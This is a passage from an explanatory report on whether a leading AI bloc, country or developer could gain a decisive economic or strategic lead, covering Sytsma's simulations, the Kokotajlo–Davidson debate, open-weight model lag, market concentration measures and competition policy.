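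Which of these happens depends largely on reinvestment, μ. The flywheel gaps would close under scarcity with μ below about 0.036, and the stable gaps would widen with μ above about 0.064. Sytsma associates a μ of 0.1 with spending about 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, a wartime level of effort. So a bloc with the stable-gap values could overcome the physical limit by investing moderately more.

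### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of competition. The 4,000 runs covered fast and slow investment and head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Learning from deployment and the effect of quality on deployment each ranged from 0 to 1, reinvestment from 0.003 to 0.1, and the technology self-feedback from −0.30 to 0.50.

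Sytsma counts how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. At that ratio, a leader that spent 10% of its income on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower earns in ten.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The gap reached 100-fold in about half of the runs and closed in only 20–24%, regardless of the length of the head start. In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. A "divergent" regime can therefore make little difference for decades.

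These percentages depend heavily on the range for s₁. If values are spread evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, s₁ is positive in about 2,500 of 4,000 runs, so most runs have self-reinforcing technology by assumption. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive s₁. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the loop between technology and deployment drove only two.

The gap became 100-fold in roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and about 5% of those without it. Every run in which the gap closed must have had a negative s₁, because a positive s₁ fails both tests in these ranges. The gap therefore closed in more than half of the runs without self-reinforcement. A reader who doubts that AI progress feeds on itself has reason to expect the blocs to converge more often than not, and to give the headline figure little weight.

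The upper limit for s₁ is also questionable. Sytsma starts with software progress of about 1.4 logarithmic units a year and supposes that automated research makes it four times as fast, which adds three times the original speed. Half of this progress affects the quality of technology, and a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying. Multiplying these figures gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. But this is the speed at which the gap widens, and s₁ is that speed divided by the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the gap is one logarithmic unit, meaning the leader is 2.7 times ahead. At a 100-fold technology lead, an s₁ of 0.5 widens the gap more than four times as fast as the calculated speed.

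### How well interventions work

Sytsma reran the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, this time letting the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and infrastructure and slows its research. In "ecosystem containment", it limits the leader's access to other markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

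| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The last column covers only about 80 runs. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to a 100-fold gap was about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, though some of the faster cases took only three.

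Denial may fail against self-reinforcing technology mainly because Sytsma assumes that denial has a weak effect. Even the strong version lowers s₁ by only 0.06. If s₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, this makes it negative in 12% of cases, almost exactly how often the policy worked. A policy that cut s₁ by 0.3 would presumably do much better, but nobody knows whether any real policy could cut it that much.

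Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, twice as often as when it waited until the gap was fivefold. Without self-reinforcement, the timing of strong denial made little difference at first, while tripling its strength raised its success rate from 30% to 93%. A follower may also lack the means to carry out denial. In reality, the United States leads in chips and is restricting its rival's supply.

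### Limits of the model

The model is linear and has no capability limits. If s₁ is 0.25, a leader that starts with technology 22% better than its rival's has technology about eight trillion times better after 20 years, even without help from deployment. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that catch-up might get stronger as the gap grows, because the follower has more to copy, and that the gap would then be very large but finite.

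The size the gap reaches depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens as it widens. If s₁ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.05 for each unit of gap, the gap stops growing when the leader's technology is 148 times better than the follower's. If s₁ falls by 0.25 per unit, the gap stops growing when the leader's technology is 2.7 times better. A 148-fold lead would probably allow one bloc to dominate the other, but a 2.7-fold lead might not.

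Sytsma also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour. If people are still needed, extra deployment adds less to output, which weakens the loop between technology and deployment. With the stable-gap values and abundant hardware, if AI provides 20% of effective labour, the loop's strength is about 0.016 instead of 0.08. This is below the threshold of 0.0225, so the gap closes. When AI provides 90%, the strength is 0.072 and the gap widens. A lead could therefore shrink for years and then start growing as AI takes over more of the work.

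The leader's outside advantages always fade in the simulations, but a difference in capability limits might not. Suppose the leader can permanently improve its technology about 5% a year faster than the follower can. With the stable-gap values and scarce hardware, the blocs coexist, but the leader's technology ends up 2.7 times as good as the follower's and its income 4.5 times as high.

The simulated leader also never starts behind in anything. Suppose instead that the leader's AI is twice as good but the follower deploys three times as much. With the flywheel values and abundant hardware, the bloc with the larger combined lead wins, so the follower eventually overtakes the leader in technology too. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports a compatible result from simulating the economies of China and the United States. The United States stays ahead while AI assists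 human workers, but China may narrow the gap or even move ahead once AI agents produce things independently, because output then depends more on how many agents a country has and how capable they are.

### Can a slow takeoff give one project a decisive lead?

Before Sytsma's model, Daniel Kokotajlo made an influential argument that gradual progress could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage (*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, 2019). He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could probably have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 times the historical pace, a three-year lead should be enough, and at 100 times, a lead of about four months.

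In Kokotajlo's toy model, a project can get such a lead even if the others together discover far more ideas. Each project can use every published idea plus the ones it keeps secret, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas in total. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, yet the United States kept its four-year monopoly on the bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

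Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the whole field finds 30 ideas a year and the leader has 90 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 900 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of the world's progress, this is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

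The correction depends on how much knowledge is public. If every project kept all its ideas secret and followed the same path, followers would stay a constant time behind the leader, as independent systems do under any shared growth law. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough of a lead. He also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found a decisive advantage plausible for a major nation but not for smaller entities such as companies.

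### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought considers how a nation might come to dominate the others without fighting. He argues that economic growth could become faster than exponential once AI and robots can replace workers, because a country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

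Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which corresponds to a β of −1. If two separate economies start with 60% and 40% of world output, the larger one's share rises as follows:

| Growth of the larger economy | Its share of world output | Growth of the smaller economy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | None |
| 2-fold | 67% | 1.5-fold |
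| 10-fold | 86% | 2.5-fold |
| 100-fold | 98% | 2.9-fold |

One objection Davidson considers is that countries trade, so a country with 25% of world output, like the United States, would face a bloc with the other 75%. To outgrow everyone else, it would first need more than half. Davidson finds it plausible that it could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar increase relative to the rest of the world would bring the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

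Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Davidson supposes that ending trade might cut everyone's output by two thirds. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in less than two years. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to negotiate better terms.

Members of a winning bloc might also fear that their partners will outgrow them next. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a national government could prevent such splits.

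Davidson takes seriously the possibility that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies, for example, would earn a lot by helping German factories build robots, but Germany would then have the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block the spread of technology.

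Even if all countries have the same capability limit, a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody has claimed yet. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is better. When technology stops improving, the others catch up and its share falls. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so almost all of it is still unclaimed. If the country has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by the time technology stops improving, it keeps that share after the others catch up.

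A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would overtake that in nine months if its machines doubled in number every month. If doubling took a year, the company would need nearly nine years, and it would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout. Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth* gives the physicist Damon Binder's estimate that a self-replicating economy with free labour would double roughly once a year. Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, but Davidson would still bet against a company outgrowing everyone else.

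### How fast can followers copy?

In the LessWrong discussion of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo replied that Davidson overrates copying. If AI speeds up a leader's research 100-fold, human engineers elsewhere still need about as long as before to reverse-engineer a product, which is obsolete by the time they succeed. The leader's secrets would also be safer, because few humans would know them. Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying about as much as inventing.

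*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed share of its capability gap with the leader each month by copying. Suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a month, the follower gains 8 from its own research, and copying closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 20 points. If the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in 2.2 months.

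Now suppose everyone's research becomes four times as fast. If copying still closes 10% of the gap each month, the gap grows to 80 points but the follower is still 2.2 months behind. If copying also becomes four times as fast, the gap stays at 20 points and the lag falls to about 17 days. Kokotajlo's objection corresponds to the first case and Davidson's answer to the second.

They came closer to agreement on what a six-month lag would mean during very rapid software progress. Davidson estimated that the leader's advantage might equal having 1,000 times as many researchers who think four times as fast, and conceded that copying could then be too slow. But he expects software progress to stop eventually, after which followers would get equally good AI. If building up industry takes many more years, followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the leader's industry to grow too quickly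 for that, and thinks the leader would sabotage its rivals in the meantime.

Some recent evidence supports the view that leads shrink. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises American policymakers for assuming that an early lead in AI will last, and reports that on one measure the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But that measure covers only model quality, and as Sytsma points out in the shorter article, a rival can match a leader's best model and still fall behind in deployment and infrastructure.

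Even a very large economic lead might not give a country control over its rivals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. The second ratio is ten times Sytsma's 100-fold benchmark. Davidson accepted that he should have addressed this, but thinks a country so far ahead would probably develop technology that could disable its opponents' weapons.

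## Market concentration among AI developers

Sytsma and Davidson mostly treat a country or a bloc as one competitor, but several companies build leading AI models in the United States alone. Competition for customers could reduce these companies to a few, or even one, without any attack. The remaining companies would then receive the money that now funds many separate research programmes.

### Why large developers have an advantage

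A leading AI model costs a great deal to create and very little to run for one more customer. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra used $130 million of computing power in 2023. If training costs $1 billion and each task costs $1 to run, a developer that sells a billion tasks at $3 each makes a profit of $1 billion. A rival with the same costs that sells 100 million tasks at that price loses $800 million, even if its model is just as good. The same model can write code, check contracts and plan holidays, so a developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

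These costs have risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's recent findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending goes toward serving customers, so it isn't all a fixed cost.

Chips and skilled staff are scarce, and having one makes it easier to get the other. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers prefer employers with enough computing power to work on the best models. Newcomers often have to pay extra to hire people away from the leading developers.

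Learning from users could add to a leader's advantage, but probably by less than it did for search engines. Korinek and Vipra don't think user data is the main source of better models. They also cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that such learning can favour the firm that is behind, if the returns to extra data fall fast enough. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on user feedback could be the first technical area in which closed labs dominate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That seems plausible, since the developer of a downloaded model often can't see what people do with it.

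AI companies lack the network effects that helped social networks become dominant. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when somebody else signs up.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A single seller gives 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

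The investment firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of about 400 American business decision-makers for *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*, reports Menlo's estimate that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to language models through their programming interfaces, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. These three shares give

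55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067

and the remaining 5% can add at most 25. That is as concentrated as a market with about 2.5 equal firms. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, equivalent to about 3.5 firms.

*69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey with a different leader. Of 162 businesses, 33% mainly used OpenAI's platform to build AI agents, 24% used Google's and 11% used Anthropic's.

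| Market | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model access, 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | 2,770–2,910 |
| The same, 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | 4,070–4,090 |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | OpenAI, 33% | 1,800–2,400 |
| US business spending on open-weight models, 2026 | Moonshot, 61% | About 4,130 |

Business spending on open-weight models is about as concentrated as spending on model access as a whole, although people often expect open weights to spread the market out. Chinese developers receive 89% of open-weight spending, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, receives most of that share.

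Open-weight models also look much bigger by usage than by revenue. Menlo estimates that their share of the tokens American businesses use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Their share of spending is smaller because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models.

The choice of market boundary matters a lot. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power. A firm's market share can rise because it serves its customers better, and a national figure may not describe any market in which firms compete.

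### Why a growing market may still hold only a few firms

Korinek and Vipra observed in late 2024 that AI companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with identical products undercut one another until the price equals the running cost. Customers benefit, but developers can't recover the cost of training at that price. Korinek and Vipra compare AI companies with the digital platforms of the 2000s, which competed fiercely and lost money for years before most failed and a few became dominant. Low prices today are therefore poor evidence that many developers will survive.

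The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why growth in the market may not solve this problem. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover by leaving the market, such as the cost of training a model that nobody wants to buy.

In a standard model where n equal firms compete by choosing how much to sell, each firm gets 1/n of total sales S and keeps 1/n of that after paying its running costs, so its profit before sunk costs is S/n². New firms enter until this profit just covers the sunk cost F, which gives n = √(S/F). If F stays fixed, a market that grows 100-fold can support ten times as many firms.

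The result changes if firms can spend more to make a better product and customers will pay for it. A larger market then makes it worthwhile to spend more on quality, so F rises along with S. Suppose sunk cost is proportional to quality raised to the power γ (gamma), where twice the quality means that customers will pay twice as much. The number of firms then satisfies

n + 1/n = 2 + γ/2

The number of firms does not depend on the size of the market. If γ is 3, so that doubling quality costs eight times as much, n is 3.2 and the market supports three firms whether sales are $100 billion or $100 trillion.

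Recent figures fit this better than a fixed sunk cost. Menlo estimates that business spending on using AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. With a fixed sunk cost, that growth would have made room for about 2.3 times as many equal-sized firms. Instead, the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69%. One year of an investor's estimates can't confirm a theory, though, and newcomers need time to build data centres.

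Korinek and Vipra argued that a market of a given size can support fewer developers as training gets more expensive, but that better models also enlarge the market. They considered it unclear whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

### How capability limits change the number of survivors

Sutton's result depends on developers being able to keep raising quality by spending more, which a plateau would prevent. Suppose quality 10 costs $10 billion and doubling quality still multiplies the cost by eight, so quality 5 costs $1.25 billion. The table applies the same model to different limits.

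| Total sales | No limit | All developers limited to 10 | One limited to 10, the rest to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 3 survive | 3 survive | 4 survive, and the leader has 57% of sales |
| $1 trillion | 3 survive | 10 survive | 14 survive, and the leader has 52% of sales |

Without a capability limit, three developers each spend about $10 billion in the smaller market and $99 billion in the larger one. With a shared limit, extra spending is useless once a developer reaches quality 10, so market growth supports more developers instead of better models. A shared limit therefore favours a multipolar outcome, at least in the market.

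Unequal limits allow even more developers to survive, because a model of quality 5 costs little to make. In the larger market, the leader has about $259 billion left after paying for training, while each of the other 13 has about $0.1 billion. Counting the survivors would hide the fact that the leader could outspend all the others on chips. In general, a leader that no rival can match keeps a share of at least one minus the ratio of the lower limit to the higher one, however much the market grows. That minimum is half in this case, 20% with limits of 10 and 8, and 90% with limits of 10 and 1.

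The weaker developers do much worse if a second company reaches quality 10. In this model, two equal leaders charge twice their running cost. A system half as good can charge only half as much, which just covers its own running cost and leaves nothing for training. So a developer with a low capability limit may be better off competing with one leader than with two, because a single leader's high prices let it charge more.

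These numbers assume that all models cost the same to run and that customers will accept twice as much work from a model half as good. Both assumptions often fail. A small model may be so cheap that customers choose it for all the easy work, and ten mediocre attempts at a mathematical proof don't add up to a correct one. Customers also want different things, which gives specialised developers some protection.

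### Imitation and distillation

In Sutton's model, firms have to pay for their own quality, but AI developers can get some of theirs from their rivals. Although GPT-4 had a clear technological lead in September 2023, Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original version. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three 17 months after its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money could catch up quickly.

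In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which spares it much of the trial and error that went into producing them. In the example with sales of $100 billion, suppose a leader of quality 10 competes with one rival of quality 5. The leader has 67% of sales and earns $44 billion before training costs. If distillation raises the rival's quality to 9, the leader's share falls to 53% and its earnings fall by more than a third, to $28 billion. The leader paid for the work behind the rival's improvement and loses earnings as a result, so it has a strong reason to stop others from copying.

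OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to prevent other developers from distilling their models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who says that these safeguards have helped to delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.AI. Yu's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (2026) reports that critics accuse Moonshot of improperly extracting capabilities from American models while developing Kimi K3. If followers depend heavily on distillation, better safeguards could put them further behind even if their chips and talent stay the same. Followers also can't distil a model that its developer keeps entirely in-house.

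Open weights make imitation much easier because a company can download a model and improve it without paying for the original training. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), the American coding company Cursor did this with a Chinese model. The practice is still fairly unusual. Menlo found that the share of AI developers who train existing models further rose from 6% to only 10% in a year, and 91% of them relied on outside partners.

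### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most recent estimate is that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the leading models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts scores from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

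The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by one day every day, because a released model stays the same. At their own releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. These few cases show no clear trend towards a shorter or longer lag. Over a longer period, the gap in test scores between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that Llama 2 scored about half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of tests, while DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024.

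Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions. But the post is older than the other estimates and doesn't cover the latest models.

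A model's gap in benchmark points can change faster than its lag in months. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that Kimi scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. Six weeks later, it was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). New releases probably explain much of the change, although the index also changes its tests between versions.

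A three-month lead makes the leader 1.2 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. All these lag estimates cover only public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag that matters for control could therefore be longer than these estimates.

Losing access to overseas chips would probably lengthen the lag behind the leading model. The Business Times' sources say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. If each new Kimi model is three months behind the leader at release, Moonshot's lag varies between three and nine months with six-month intervals, and between three and 15 months with 12-month intervals. Its lag at release would probably grow as well. Other open-weight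 developers might release competitive models in between, but those in China face the same restrictions. One source said the new US rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Scarcity may also lead developers to use their chips more efficiently. Z.AI has released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size.

### How long does a lead last?

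The developer with the most capable model changes often. Korinek and Vipra report that Anthropic took first place on a popular leaderboard in March 2024 and Google did so in August, and that OpenAI regained it through new releases. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI identical scores in late November 2026.

A lead also loses its commercial value quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. This cost falls about 13-fold a year on average. It falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, by 66% in a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. They suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr objects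 that investors are subsidising prices, so the true cost may be falling more slowly.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. A developer that reaches a plateau while others continue to improve would therefore lose its price premium within months. If all developers reach the same plateau, none will keep a premium based on capability for long, and they would have to compete on price, service and customer habits.

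Revenue has become more concentrated even though leads have remained short. Many customers apparently pay for each new best model as it comes out. TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'* reports that Anthropic earned more from tokens than any competitor in July 2026, at higher prices and lower volume. A company can therefore dominate sales with a lead of only a few months if it keeps renewing that lead.

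Customers can also switch developers easily through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one interface. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) lists xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as the most used model on the platform in the first week of December 2025. On 30 November 2026, customers there spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). One day's spending on one platform is weak evidence about the whole industry, especially since OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed for switching.

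Total revenue would be a better guide, but the available figures conflict. Parekh puts annualized revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, which is only $40 billion a year. For both figures to be right, OpenAI's revenue would have had to grow by about 75% within a few months, so they may measure different things. Anthropic seems to be ahead in revenue, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

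### What concentration shows about control

A company can monopolize a market without being a singleton. In August 2024, a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, where it handled about 90% of queries. That share alone would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration above 8,000 out of a maximum of 10,000, yet a judge could still order Google to change how it does business. No court outside a singleton could do that to it. US law allows a company to gain a monopoly by making a better product, but not to gain or keep one by unfairly shutting out competitors.

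An unconcentrated market does not prove that power is widely spread. A developer could keep its best model for its own research and sell nothing, leaving it with zero market share. If self-improvement then put it far ahead of its rivals, its lead might not show up in market shares until it sold the results.

Many companies may also depend on a single model. If 100 software companies each have 1% of a market, the index for that market is 100. If they all rent the same AI model, the index for the models they use is 10,000. The model's developer could raise the price for all of them, change how their products behave or cut them off.

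A developer loses most of this control once customers download the model's weights. Moonshot receives 61% of American businesses' spending on open-weight models, but it can't switch off copies that customers run on their own computers. Those copies could still share a flaw or hidden behaviour that the developer introduced, so a single mistake might affect thousands of companies at once.

A chip supplier may have power over competing AI developers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Ten equal AI developers would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,000, but if they all needed chips from one company, that company could decide which of them grew. Google is less exposed to this risk because it designs its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter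 of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million Nvidia H100s.

Companies that rent out computing power can have a similar hold over AI developers. When Korinek and Vipra wrote their paper, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models. They warned that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI.

A chip company wants to sell chips, which limits its willingness to refuse customers. A government that controls exports doesn't depend on those sales in the same way. If Moonshot's expectations are right, a US government decision could double the time between a Chinese company's major models, even though no American developer has a monopoly. But export controls mainly limit a developer's growth, because it can keep using the chips it already owns. They would give a government power close to a singleton's only if they covered every serious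 rival and lasted until none of them could find another supplier.

### What competition authorities can do

Authorities can block mergers that would concentrate the market further. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. Using Menlo's figures, merging OpenAI with Google's AI business would add 2 × 31 × 9 = 558 points. Under the 2023 guidelines, authorities presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and takes a market above 1,800. But companies can get much of the benefit without a formal merger. In 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence.

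Korinek and Vipra suggest several other measures, including common technical standards that make switching easier and rules against favouring some customers over others. They also consider requiring leading labs to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. This would help trailing labs keep up, but it could also spread dangerous capabilities, and Korinek and Vipra accept that safety may limit how much labs can share.

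Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union issued a joint statement in July 2024 about concentrated control over chips, data and other inputs. But competition cases are slow. The US government sued Google over search in October 2020 and waited almost four years for the ruling. If one lab pulled ahead of the others as fast as some researchers expect, a case of that length would probably end long after the competition between labs was over.
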